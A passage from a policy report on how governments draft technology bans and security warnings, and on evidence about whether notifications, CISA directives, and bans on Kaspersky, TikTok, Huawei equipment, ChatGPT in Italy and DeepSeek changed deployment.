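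| Section 6604 | The DeepSeek application and its successors | Not named | Covers systems they run for intelligence agencies | Standards due within 60 days |
| Virginia's order | Any application developed by DeepSeek | Not named | Covers those with the app on government-issued devices | Deletion by 12 February 2025 |

Virginia's ban is the easiest of the four to obey, because an employee can check a phone for the app, but it is also the easiest to get around.

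### Supplier or product

A ban on a supplier still applies when an app is renamed or a new version is released. The Acronis order is an extreme example. It covers the company, its parent, its affiliates and every product and service they sell, according to Morgan Lewis. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* lists extending and renewing contracts among the things a FASCSA order forbids, so agencies can't do either for these products and services.

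A ban on everything a company makes also covers products without the fault that prompted it. That may be right when the government distrusts the company's owners, because any product could carry the risk, but it is excessive when the problem is a weakness in one iOS app. The drafter should be able to give a reason for banning each product covered, and DHS's reasons don't easily justify banning everything DeepSeek makes.

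A ban also needs a careful definition of the supplier. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarises a Senate bill that covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or from a company that High Flyer owns. A change of ownership on paper could take a later product outside that definition. DHS uses the word "affiliates", which is less precise but harder to evade.

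Some drafters avoid naming a supplier. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the proposed No Adversarial AI Act would have officials keep a public list of AI tools "produced or developed" by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and would bar agencies from using the listed tools, with narrow exceptions. A public list makes compliance easier. If it also names derived products, each agency no longer has to work out what a model was derived from.

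The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went further in an early draft of a contract clause. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the draft barred foreign AI systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by" non-US entities, without defining when a system counts as developed in the United States. This wording repeated the problem with the DeepSeek phrase on a much larger scale and would have affected, for example, an American company's product built on a French model. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA incorporated some public comments before issuing the clause. According to Covington, the final version took effect on 19 October. The DeepSeek order became public the same day.

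### Host or weights

The drafter has to decide which of these the government objects to. If it objects to having data in China, the ban needs only one sentence, saying that agencies may not use any product that sends data to a server that DeepSeek or an affiliate controls. Agencies could still use DeepSeek's weights on an American host. An administrator can test compliance by watching where a product's traffic goes, but would have to ask the supplier about traffic that passes through another company's server first.

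If the objection is also to the weights, the order could add any product that runs weights DeepSeek has released, or weights made by further training, merging or compressing them. It should then exclude products whose developers only used DeepSeek's answers, code or published methods. This definition would ban Perplexity's version of R1 but not the start-up's Llama model.

The exclusion carries some risk, because a model trained on DeepSeek's answers can pick up their slant, and conceivably something worse that somebody planted in them. A government worried about this could delete the exclusion for answers, but it would then have to rely almost entirely on developers' honesty about their training data, since an outsider usually can't prove where a model's training text came from. For most civilian agencies, the small and rather speculative gain in safety doesn't seem worth the trouble.

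### Agencies or contractors

DHS's stated reasons cover prompts from government vendors as well as employees, but the removal half of the order applies to agency systems. If a consultant pastes a draft regulation into DeepSeek's app on the consulting firm's laptop, the data reaches China just as it would from a government laptop. The order doesn't directly cover the firm's laptop, so whether this use is banned depends on the clause in the firm's contract.

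That clause forbids "use", but according to the National Law Review, it leaves contractors to guess what the word means and whether they must report a use they discover. The consultant's draft regulation probably counts as use in performing the contract. A firm whose marketing department runs DeepSeek for unrelated clients probably doesn't violate the clause. A programmer who asks DeepSeek a general question about a piece of code and puts the answer into government software falls between these two cases.

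Extending the ban to everything a contractor does would remove the doubt, but it would also let the government restrict which AI services a firm uses in its private business, even if the firm only sells it office chairs. A narrower rule would bar contractors from entering government information into a banned service on any device, without restricting the rest of their business. For products they sell to agencies, the contract could require them to name the underlying model and its host in the bid, and to tell the agency before either changes.

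## Checking whether warnings and deadlines changed deployment

A clear warning or a well-drafted order may still change nothing. The counts of exposed OpenClaw installations did not isolate the effect of the warnings from other influences. Isolating it requires comparing people who received a warning with similar people who did not. Researchers have done this several times, but almost always with ordinary software such as web servers, so their results apply to AI products only by analogy.

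### Experiments with a comparison group

*Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li 2019) describes an experiment on Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let anyone read parts of a server's memory. Three weeks after the flaw became public in April 2014, many servers were still vulnerable. Li and other researchers scanned the internet for these servers, looked up whom to contact, and randomly split about 4,600 contacts into two groups. They emailed warnings to one group on 28 April and to the other on 7 May, so the second group served as a comparison for nine days.

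After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had patched at least one machine on their list, against 26.8% in the second. The emails raised the repair rate by about 13 percentage points, or almost half. This is a generous measure, since a contact with fifty vulnerable machines counted as soon as it fixed one. The experiment also can't show whether the emails raised the final level of repair, because the second group caught up after getting its own email and both ended at around 57%.

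Heartbleed had been in the news around the world, and all 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about it. Most said that their own scans had missed the machines that were still vulnerable, or that they did not control those machines. The emails probably helped because they listed the machines, which a public advisory doesn't do.

A later experiment, published in 2016 as "You've Got Vulnerability", compared notifying the contacts for vulnerable systems directly with going through computer emergency response teams (CERTs). It covered servers with faulty IPv6 settings, industrial control systems open to the internet, and machines that attackers can use to amplify a flood of traffic. Two days after Li and colleagues sent detailed emails directly to the IPv6 contacts, 9.8% had fixed something. The figure was 3.1% when the researchers gave the list to national CERTs instead,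 and 1.4% when they gave it to US-CERT, the American team.

After two weeks, the direct emails had raised the repair rate to 2.4 times the rate without emails for the IPv6 servers and three times for the control systems. Even the most successful group reached only 18%, so the rate without emails was at most about 7.5%. For IPv6, that rate comes from scans before the emails, which are a weaker comparison than a random control group. The emails made no measurable difference to repairs of the amplifying machines, whose operators had already been targeted by several campaigns.

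US-CERT's group did no better than contacts who received no message. This may have had little to do with how operators regard CERTs, because one national CERT that should have heard from US-CERT told the researchers it had received nothing. A CERT with a list of vulnerable machines should at least check that the list reaches the people who run those machines.

Delivery was an even bigger problem in *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), an experiment on flaws in websites. Only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports sent, or 5.8%, reached their recipients. Owners of vulnerable sites who read a report made a repair about 40% of the time. Multiplying these rates suggests that roughly 2% of all reports led to a repair. About a quarter of the sites were no longer exploitable after a month, so most of those repairs must have had other causes.

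### Who sends the message, and how

Paper letters avoid spam filters. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) compared letters and emails warning operators of German websites that their sites were leaking technical details, database copies or keys. After a month, 59.0% of those who got a letter had fixed every leak on all their sites, compared with 40.0% of those who got an email and 4.3% of those who got neither. Sending 500 letters cost about €400.

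They also tried adding a description of how an attacker could use the leak. It made little difference in emails but lowered the repair rate for letters from 64.3% to 51.9%. Nobody knows why, but one guess is that the description made the letter look like a sales pitch from a security company. Advisories routinely include such descriptions on the assumption that they motivate people, so that assumption is worth testing again.

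Who sends a warning and what reason it gives also affect compliance. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, wrote to the owners of 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics without a privacy setting German authorities require. After two months and one reminder, 56.6% of the notified owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group. Up to 76.3% of owners fixed it when they received letters from a university law group that called the problem a breach of the law, compared with 33.9% of those who received emails from computer scientists that mentioned only privacy.

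Before the reminder went out, 49.9% of owners whose message mentioned fines had complied, compared with 30.4% of those whose message mentioned only privacy. More than a third of the owners who complied removed Google Analytics altogether. Seven months later, only 3.5% of the repaired sites had the problem again.

| Experiment | What counts as a repair | Measured after | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
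| Heartbleed, email | At least one machine | 8 days | 26.8% | 39.5% |
| IPv6 servers and control systems, detailed email | At least one machine | 2 weeks | At most 7.5% | At most 18% |
| German website leaks, email | All the recipient's sites | 1 month | 4.3% | 40.0% |
| German website leaks, letter | All the recipient's sites | 1 month | 4.3% | 59.0% |
| German privacy setting, all messages | The site, weighted by owner | 2 months | 9.2% | 56.6% |

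The high German figures probably won't carry over to AI agents. German law requires nearly all website owners to publish a postal address, and the researchers collected these by hand. Somebody who runs OpenClaw on a rented server publishes no address, so a warning would have to go through the cloud company. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of web hosting companies, found that many do not closely monitor abuse or make their customers fix problems. The German problems were also easy to fix, while closing an agent's port may cut off the remote access its owner wanted.

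Quarantining devices works better than notifying their owners. *Am I Infected?* (2025) summarises earlier trials in which internet providers quarantined customers' infected devices. Most customers cleaned up their devices, while emails alone had no observable effect. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) turned to quarantine for machines that were vulnerable but not infected, because ordinary notifications had produced disappointing repair rates. A cloud company could do the same with an exposed agent by blocking its port until the owner sets a proper password.

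### How a flaw enters the catalog

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive from November 2021, created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog and required US federal agencies to fix every flaw in it by a deadline. To enter the catalog, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy such as an update. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, adds that failed attacks count as evidence but scanning for the flaw does not. If CISA isn't fully confident in a report of exploitation, it leaves the flaw out.

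These criteria exclude much of what worries people about AI agents. Agents' general weakness to hidden instructions has no clear remedy, so it can't be listed in the catalog. The OpenClaw flaw in the Belgian warning had a number and an update, but the Belgian centre knew of no attacks, so on that evidence the flaw wouldn't have qualified either. An AI product's absence from the catalog is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe.

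Directive 22-01 gave agencies two weeks to fix flaws numbered in 2021 or later and six months for older ones, though CISA could change these defaults. Edwards finds that three weeks became the usual deadline from early 2022. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not apply the fix in time had to take the affected machine off its network.

That rule is difficult for anyone who can't install an update. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), with industrial systems in mind, examined all 1,391 flaws listed by August 2025. Only 13.4% came with specific instructions for reducing the risk without a patch.

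### Repair times inside and outside government

Edwards wrote his report for Bitsight, a vendor of security ratings. Bitsight scans organisations from the outside, so the report covers only the fifth or so of the catalog that such scans can detect. Organisations took a median of 175 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. On average, they fixed 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline, though most had no duty to meet it. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than others to meet the deadline. If the others met about 40% of their deadlines, agencies still missed about 35% of theirs.

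CISA also states that organisations fix listed flaws 3.5 times faster than other flaws. This is probably Bitsight's result again, not a second measurement, because 621 divided by 175 is about 3.5.

CISA's own data show a much smaller gap than Bitsight's 446 days. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that listed flaws were repaired on average nine days sooner than unlisted ones, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing machines. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from comparing means with medians, or from the different mix of organisations and flaws.

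Neither gap measures what the catalog achieved, because organisations would probably fix these flaws faster even without it. Every listed flaw has a remedy, while some unlisted ones have none and stay open indefinitely. Attackers are already using the listed flaws, so the supplier and the press are likely urging people to fix them. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* cites a Bitsight finding that organisations fixed listed flaws 2.5 times faster if ransomware gangs used them. Listing alone can't explain this difference, because all of the flaws compared were in the catalog. Fear of ransomware probably explains a good deal of it, although CISA also tends to set shorter deadlines for such flaws.

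Comparing agencies with other organisations on the same list of flaws avoids some of these problems. Goldstein and colleagues report that the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% in federal agencies. It fell by 31% among the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's free scanning service. If agencies would also have improved by 31% without a binding order, their share would have fallen to 69% of its starting level. It fell to 28%, so on that assumption the order cut the share by a further 59% or so (1 − 28/69).

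This comparison is rough because outside organisations could read the catalog too, so it may account for part of their 31%. They had also volunteered for scanning, and agencies may have started with more easy repairs left to make. Still, the gap is large enough that the binding order probably had some effect.

Figures without a comparison group are harder to use. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the average repair time among infrastructure operators in the scanning service fell from 60 days to 30 over two years. But the number of operators enrolled nearly doubled in that period, so quicker newcomers could have lowered the average even if nobody improved. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) reviews the American government's orders and legal threats after a serious flaw was found in the widely used program Log4j in 2021, and finds little data on whether they had an effect.

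### The directive of June 2026

Directive 26-04 merged 22-01 with an older directive on internet-facing systems. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's criteria: the flaw is exposed to the internet, it is listed in a catalog, an attack on it can be automated, and an attacker would gain total control. The agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

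The law firm Wiley calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It says agencies may lack the information to judge whether an attack can be automated, and that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers use before CISA lists them. But for some flaws, even three days is too slow. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* cites a Google report finding that attackers start exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists. The check for intruders may therefore protect agencies more than a shorter deadline would.

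Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, so it is too early to compare repair times under the two directives. CISA has made that comparison easier by requiring agencies to tag their publicly exposed machines and confirm the list of addresses every quarter. Without that list, an agency can meet every deadline on the machines it knows about and never check the others, which seems to have happened with Heartbleed.

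### Direct warnings about ransomware

CISA also contacts organisations outside the federal government. Under the Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, which it started in March 2023, CISA looks for internet-facing machines with flaws that ransomware gangs use and warns their owners directly. As with the Heartbleed emails, owners learn that a particular machine is vulnerable, which they would not learn from a public advisory.

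A common measure of a warning programme, the share of recipients who then fix the machine, overstates its effect because some owners would have acted anyway. In the Heartbleed experiment, more than a quarter of the contacts who had not yet received an email started patching within the same eight days. If 40% of owners repair their machines after a warning and 27% would have done so without one, the warning caused about a third of the repairs.

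CISA could measure the effect of its calls at almost no cost. When it finds more vulnerable machines in a day than its staff can call about, it could choose at random whom to call first, then compare that group with those still waiting before making the remaining calls.

### Warning fatigue and overload

People also get used to warnings. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that most quantitative studies have found that users dismiss security and privacy notifications more often than the designers would like. The third message to the German website owners was an invitation to a survey, but by then some of them recognised the researchers' letterhead and stopped reading. They wrote back to ask why they were hearing about a problem they had already fixed.

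In that study, Maass and colleagues also accidentally sent reminders threatening fines to owners whose first letter had not mentioned any. Only about 30% of these owners then complied, compared with 45% of those who had read about fines from the start. The team had not planned this comparison and had no proper control group for it, but it suggests that a mild first warning can weaken a stronger one later.

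Fatigue is easy to confuse with overload. A tired reader could act on warnings but has stopped paying attention to them, while an overloaded administrator reads every warning but doesn't have time to act on them all. Clearer wording might help the tired reader but does not help the administrator. In 2023, CISA added about 17 flaws a month to the catalog. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, citing Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, reports that organisations now face significantly more listed flaws than a year earlier and that the median time to patch has risen from 32 days. The security company Qualys, whose data VPN Central describes, thinks manual patching has reached a "human ceiling".

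Directive 26-04 reduces overload by letting agencies postpone low-risk repairs. OpenClaw's administrators had no such help with about six new advisories a day. A CERT could help them by publishing one weekly notice that names the oldest version that is still safe, and issuing a separate warning only when a flaw is being used by attackers or exposes people with an ordinary installation.

### How attackers respond to a public list

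Attackers can read the catalog too, so if everybody fixes listed flaws first, unlisted ones stay open longer and become more attractive. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which defenders can protect only a limited number of machines in each period. They start either with listed flaws ("evidence-first") or with the flaws that look most harmful when published ("score-first"). The attacker sees which rule they use and develops an exploit only if the expected return is higher than the cost.

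One example has two flaws. Flaw A affects 40 machines and does 2 units of damage per machine in each period. It never gets onto the list because it has no official remedy, though the model still lets defenders protect the machines. Flaw B affects 100 machines, does 1 unit of damage per machine in each period, and gets listed. If the attacker already exploits B, also exploiting A adds 228.8 units of damage under score-first but 379.9 under evidence-first, because evidence-first leaves A's machines open for longer.

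Suppose each exploit costs 360 units. Under score-first, the attacker exploits only B, and the defenders lose 650.5 units. Under evidence-first, the attacker exploits both flaws, and the defenders lose 954.8. Under existing practice, adding A would bring the attacker only 340.6 units, less than the exploit's cost, so old records would contain only attacks on B. An analyst who tested the rules on those records would have calculated a loss of 574.9 under evidence-first and 650.5 under score-first, and would have wrongly recommended evidence-first.

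In the larger simulations, the same reversal appeared at one intermediate development cost. On past data, evidence-first was better by 3.0% of the loss under existing practice, but score-first was better by 4.7% once the attacker adapted. The ranking changed when the attacker believed about 43% of defenders had adopted the rule. At a lower and a higher cost, the two methods agreed.

All the costs in the model are invented, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not how often it happens. With an accurate score for harm, score-first did better when exploits were cheap, and evidence-first did better when they were expensive. Jiang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that an automated search of the Linux kernel produced working exploits for an average of $359 each in AI model usage at the development stage. The harm score reflects internet exposure and whether attackers can automate the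 attack, which are also two of the criteria in directive 26-04. If AI keeps making exploits cheaper, CISA may have good reason to give those two criteria more weight than the catalog.

### A sound test for an AI warning

A CERT that wants to know whether its warning about exposed OpenClaw installations works should start counting them before it publishes the warning. Daily scans over the preceding four weeks would show whether exposure was already falling. The scans should all use the same scanner and the same search, which should cover all the product's names. They should also record each installation's version and whether its port is open, because an owner may fix one and not the other.

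The CERT then needs a comparison group. Everyone can see a public advisory, but the CERT can also send direct messages and choose at random which operators get them first. It should randomise by operator rather than by machine, since somebody who hears about one server will probably fix their others too. Comparing countries is a weaker alternative because news of a warning spreads across borders.

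In a hypothetical example, the operators of 4,000 vulnerable installations get the message now, and the operators of another 4,000 get it four weeks later. After four weeks, 2,400 installations in the first group and 3,000 in the second remain vulnerable.

| | Early message | Late message |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable at the start | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Vulnerable after four weeks | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Repaired or gone | 1,600 (40%) | 1,000 (25%) |

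The message's effect is the difference between the groups, 15 percentage points or 600 installations. Without the second group, a CERT would probably have attributed all 1,600 to the message.

The groups also have to be large enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of operators needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

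where p₁ and p₂ are the repair rates without and with the message. If the CERT expects 10% and 15%, n comes to about 680. A small country might not have that many OpenClaw operators, so several CERTs would have to run the test together.

Delaying a warning for some people is hard to justify when attackers are already using the flaw. In that case, the CERT should warn everyone at once and randomise something else, such as the sender, the wording or whether the message includes a deadline.

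The scans should run daily for two weeks, since most repairs in the earlier experiments came within that time, and then less often. They should track each installation separately. An installation that disappears may have been patched behind a closed port, switched off or moved to a new address, and scans often can't distinguish between these, a problem Li also had. Random assignment mostly solves this problem when comparing the two groups, because addresses change in both, but the CERT should still report confirmed updates separately from disappearances. A final scan after six months would show whether owners had reopened the port or fallen behind on updates again.

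Internet scans can't detect agents on laptops behind a firewall, which ClawJacked could also hijack. For government computers, the CERT could ask departments for software inventories from before and after the warning. For other computers, it could ask the developer how many installations check for updates and which versions they run.

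## Checking whether bans changed deployment

A ban can change deployment in three ways. The people it binds may remove the product, people it doesn't bind may also stop using it, and either group may switch to another product, which may or may not be safer. Each effect needs to be measured separately, because a ministry could remove an app from every work phone while its staff kept using it at home.

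The evidence on bans is weaker than the evidence on warnings. Researchers testing warnings could randomly choose who got a message first, but governments don't impose bans at random, so most of the evidence on bans consists of deployment counts from before and after a ban. A count may fall because of the ban, the publicity around it, or a rival product getting cheaper or better.

### Kaspersky in federal agencies

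The longest American record concerns Kaspersky's antivirus software. The Department of Homeland Security issued its directive, *Removal of Kaspersky-branded Products*, on 13 September 2017. Agencies had to find the products by 13 October, plan their removal by 12 November and start removing them by 12 December. They also had to report how many machines had each product and how they had searched, then report progress every 30 days until they had removed every product.

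Jeanette Manfra, a senior DHS cybersecurity official, gave the first results at a congressional hearing on 14 November, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Survey of Compliance with the DHS Directive* (2018). She said that 96 of 102 agencies had reported and that about 15% of them, or roughly 14 agencies, had found Kaspersky. The six that had not reported were very small, some with only six to ten people, and lacked the tools to search. Manfra believed that few agencies had deliberately chosen the software and that it had mostly come with something else they bought, such as a new computer.

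NASA had very little Kaspersky software to remove because it had used a rival product, Symantec, since 2010. Between 2013 and August 2017 it found Kaspersky preinstalled on a small number of machines and removed it, so in October it could report that it had none. The Department of Defense, which was partly exempt from the directive, searched its systems anyway and found none either.

Two days after the second deadline, some agencies still hadn't sent in a removal plan, in some cases because they had already removed the software. DHS had not penalised anyone under this directive or the five others it had issued.

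The directive probably caused the removals in those 14 or so agencies, since no better rival product had appeared that autumn. But about 85% of the agencies that reported had nothing to remove. If DHS had published only that nearly every agency was free of Kaspersky in the end, the directive would have looked far more effective than it was.

The removal may also have been incomplete. In mid-2024, almost seven years later, Umbelino and Olcott of Bitsight reported in *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban* that several federal bodies were still contacting Kaspersky's update servers. They concede that some of this traffic may come from people researching Kaspersky rather than using it. It might also come from Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which the directive didn't cover.

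The directive had no legal force outside the federal government, and many companies kept the software. Umbelino and Olcott counted about 2,540 American organisations that appeared to be using it in mid-2024, and their worldwide list included 238 of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue. IBM suggests in a commentary that the 2017 decision still hurt Kaspersky, because companies that wanted government work were better off with another product. This is a plausible inference, but Microsoft's antivirus program, which comes with Windows at no extra cost, would have taken customers from Kaspersky even without a ban.

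### Kaspersky after the ban on sales

The Commerce Department's June 2024 ban covered sales to everyone in the United States. The department based its decision on whether the products "can be used strategically to cause harm to the United States" (quoted in Fortune, 2024), not on how well they caught viruses.

Bitsight counted again on 30 November, two months after the last part of the ban took effect. In *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott report that 58% of the American organisations seen using Kaspersky earlier in the year appeared to have stopped. More than 1,000 had not, and 19 government agencies were still contacting Kaspersky's update servers. The 19 may include state and local agencies, which the 2017 directive didn't bind. Those still using Kaspersky weren't necessarily breaking any rule, since the ban lets people keep using software they already have.

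Use fell faster in places with no such ban. Worldwide, the number of organisations using the product dropped from nearly 22,000 in April 2024 to around 8,000 in November, or about 64%. In Germany, which had only issued a warning, it dropped by 69%. That warning dates from 2022, so it can't easily explain the 2024 fall.

Umbelino and Olcott credit the American ban with the worldwide fall. It may well have contributed, since a multinational company that has to replace its antivirus software in the United States might also replace it elsewhere, and foreign buyers may have wondered how long the supplier would last. But the evidence is mainly the timing. The count starts in April, only two months before the Commerce Department announced the ban, so any decline already under way would look like an effect of the ban. The numbers also depend a lot on the method. The July analysis found over 14 million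 internet addresses contacting Kaspersky's servers in "recent weeks", while the later one put the monthly figure for April at over 7 million.

In the United States, the ban explains the removal of Kaspersky much better than publicity does, because the company closed its American business and could no longer supply updates. Some of the removal wasn't the customers' decision. In September, Kaspersky sent out an update that replaced its own program with another antivirus program, UltraAV, on its American customers' machines. Umbelino and Olcott note that customers reportedly got no warning and that some national security specialists objected. The swap demonstrated the Commerce Department's concern that a supplier with that much access can install whatever it likes. Substitution also needs a separate check, because these customers lost one program with deep access to their computers and received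 another that they hadn't chosen. Some consumers found ways to keep Kaspersky, according to TechRadar's *Kaspersky antivirus still being used in US despite ban*.

### TikTok at the tax authority

The evidence for TikTok is better than traffic counts because auditors inspected the devices. Congress banned the app from federal devices in December 2022. On 27 February 2023, the White House budget office gave agencies 30 days to find and remove it and to block traffic to it, and somewhat longer to change their contracts. The Treasury's inspector general for tax then checked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

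The IRS blocked TikTok on most of its devices before the law required it. *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, 2023) reports that, according to management, the IRS had always blocked TikTok on its computers and had blocked the site on 6,300 mobile devices in October 2022, two months before Congress passed the ban. The ban therefore can't explain most of the blocking, although years of publicity about TikTok might.

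The gaps involved devices that the IRS managed separately. Its criminal investigators had more than 2,800 mobile devices that could open TikTok's website, and about 900 investigators could reach it from their computers. The law allows exceptions for law enforcement, but by August 2023, five months after the deadline, the investigators' division had neither asked for one nor blocked the site. The IRS rejected the auditors' recommendation to block it on the mobile devices. The communications team had another 23 phones and tablets outside the central management system, and the IRS brought those under control in August.

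Another dispute was whether the ban covered the personal phones that about 770 people used for work. The IRS said it didn't, and that the agency couldn't dictate what people did on their own phones without violating their constitutional rights. The budget office told the auditors that the ban did apply. A later, undated listing by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration still showed the recommendation on personal phones as open.

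Compliance was worse in contracts, which were supposed to include a standard clause telling contractors that they also had to stay off TikTok when working for the government. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2024) examined 216 contract actions from the clause's first eleven weeks and found that 118, or 55%, lacked it. Contracting officers had left it out of 68 of 163 new contracts and solicitations, and 50 of 53 extensions of existing contracts. The IRS agreed that 98 of the 118 should have had the clause. It blamed the timing of the new rule and, in most cases, simple omission.

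These audits checked whether people could reach TikTok and whether the paperwork was right, but not how many people used the app, so the effect on actual use could be larger or smaller than the gaps suggest. The IRS is also only one agency. Still, a ban on an AI chatbot would probably have the same gaps. An employee can open a chatbot in a browser on any device that the central filter doesn't cover, and a contractor whose contract extension lacks the clause may never hear of the ban.

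### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Removing an app costs very little, but removing Chinese telecom equipment from American networks is expensive. A House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but publicity alone did little, and small rural carriers kept buying the companies' equipment because it was cheap and worked. In 2020 the government designated both companies as security risks, and Congress set up a programme to pay smaller carriers to replace the equipment they already had.

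Congress had provided $1.9 billion for the programme, far less than the $4.98 billion in costs approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs it. Carriers at first received only about 39.5% of their approved costs, according to the FCC. In May 2024 the FCC's chair told Congress that nearly 40% of the carriers couldn't afford the work (RCR Wireless, *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding*, 2024). Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion that December, and the FCC has since repaid the loan by auctioning radio spectrum.

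With full funding, most carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) found that by 15 June they had certified complete removal for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%. For some of the others, carriers had finished removal but not yet certified it. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reported that the FCC gave 26 companies more time in May because of problems such as late equipment and slow permits. Neenan's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reported that the FCC also gave four rural carriers more time in June.

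The legal duty and the subsidy together explain these removals. The government had to pay for the replacements because no better rival had drawn the carriers away. The removals have taken six years since the designation, and for much of that time the main obstacle was a lack of money rather than carriers' refusal to comply.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the best-studied ban on an AI product. The country's data protection authority announced the ban on 31 March 2023, and it took effect the next day. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns.

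Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University in Australia, treated Italy's ban as a natural experiment. Using time-stamped public records from the code-sharing site GitHub, they measured how Italian users' activity changed from the week before the ban to the week after, and subtracted the change among users in neighbouring countries. This should cancel out anything that affected all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. The study has two versions, with quite different results.

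| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Compared with | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main days compared | 27–28 March and 3–4 April | 27–30 March and 3–6 April |
| Main measure | Publishing a finished version of a program | Any productive activity, such as changing code |
| Result | About 50% lower for users who listed an employer or other organisation | No significant change overall |

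The 50% figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). On a typical day, about 2.4% of the users with an affiliation published a release, and the ban appeared to lower this by 1.2 percentage points for two working days. There was no significant difference over the next three working days. The result is a little fragile, because Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity on two groups of users and found a significant effect in only one of the eight comparisons.

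*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces the earlier paper and does not repeat its finding of a 50% fall, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of the ban's effect. In the larger sample, the chance that an Italian user did any productive work on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points from a base of 23%, well within the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, relative to that base.

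The effects differed between newer and older accounts. Users whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to be active in the two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Users with older accounts closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks). One explanation is that ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023 and beginners lost time on mistakes they couldn't spot. Another is that ChatGPT distracted them. AI now writes far better code, so a suspension today could easily hurt beginners instead.

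Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian programmers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. This is hard to reconcile with Kreitmeir and Raschky's later result, though the two studies measure output differently. A modest, short drop in productivity is possible, but a collapse looks very unlikely.

Output is only an indirect sign of whether people stopped using ChatGPT. If it stayed level, either Italians got around the block or ChatGPT wasn't yet helping much with their work. There is decent evidence that some got around it. The easiest way is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on an index from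 0 to 100. The average increase for the week was about 21 points, perhaps because people who had found a VPN didn't need to search again.

People who search for a VPN may not use one, but the number of Italians using Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, also rose by roughly 9% that week. Use of Tor's publicly listed entry points hardly changed. *Beyond Code* also found a rise in VPN searches, which returned to normal once the ban ended.

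The ban clearly sent people looking for these tools, since the jump came on the first working day and no new rival explains it. It is much less clear how far the ban reduced the use of ChatGPT. The effect was probably larger in offices than at home, because many employers forbid VPNs on their networks. Programmers could also turn to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology and that the ban didn't cover. An Italian who switched to Copilot would have counted as a success for the ban, even though they were still sending code to an American AI service.

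### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The 2025 bans on DeepSeek are harder to judge from national totals, because most of them covered only government devices. Even full compliance with the Australian government's ban would barely change the number of Australians with the app. Apps that grow as fast as DeepSeek's did also usually lose users once the novelty wears off, so a decline after a ban may have another cause. A fair test would compare weekly users in countries that suspended the app for everyone with weekly users in similar countries that didn't. It would also track traffic to DeepSeek's servers separately from downloads of its weights.

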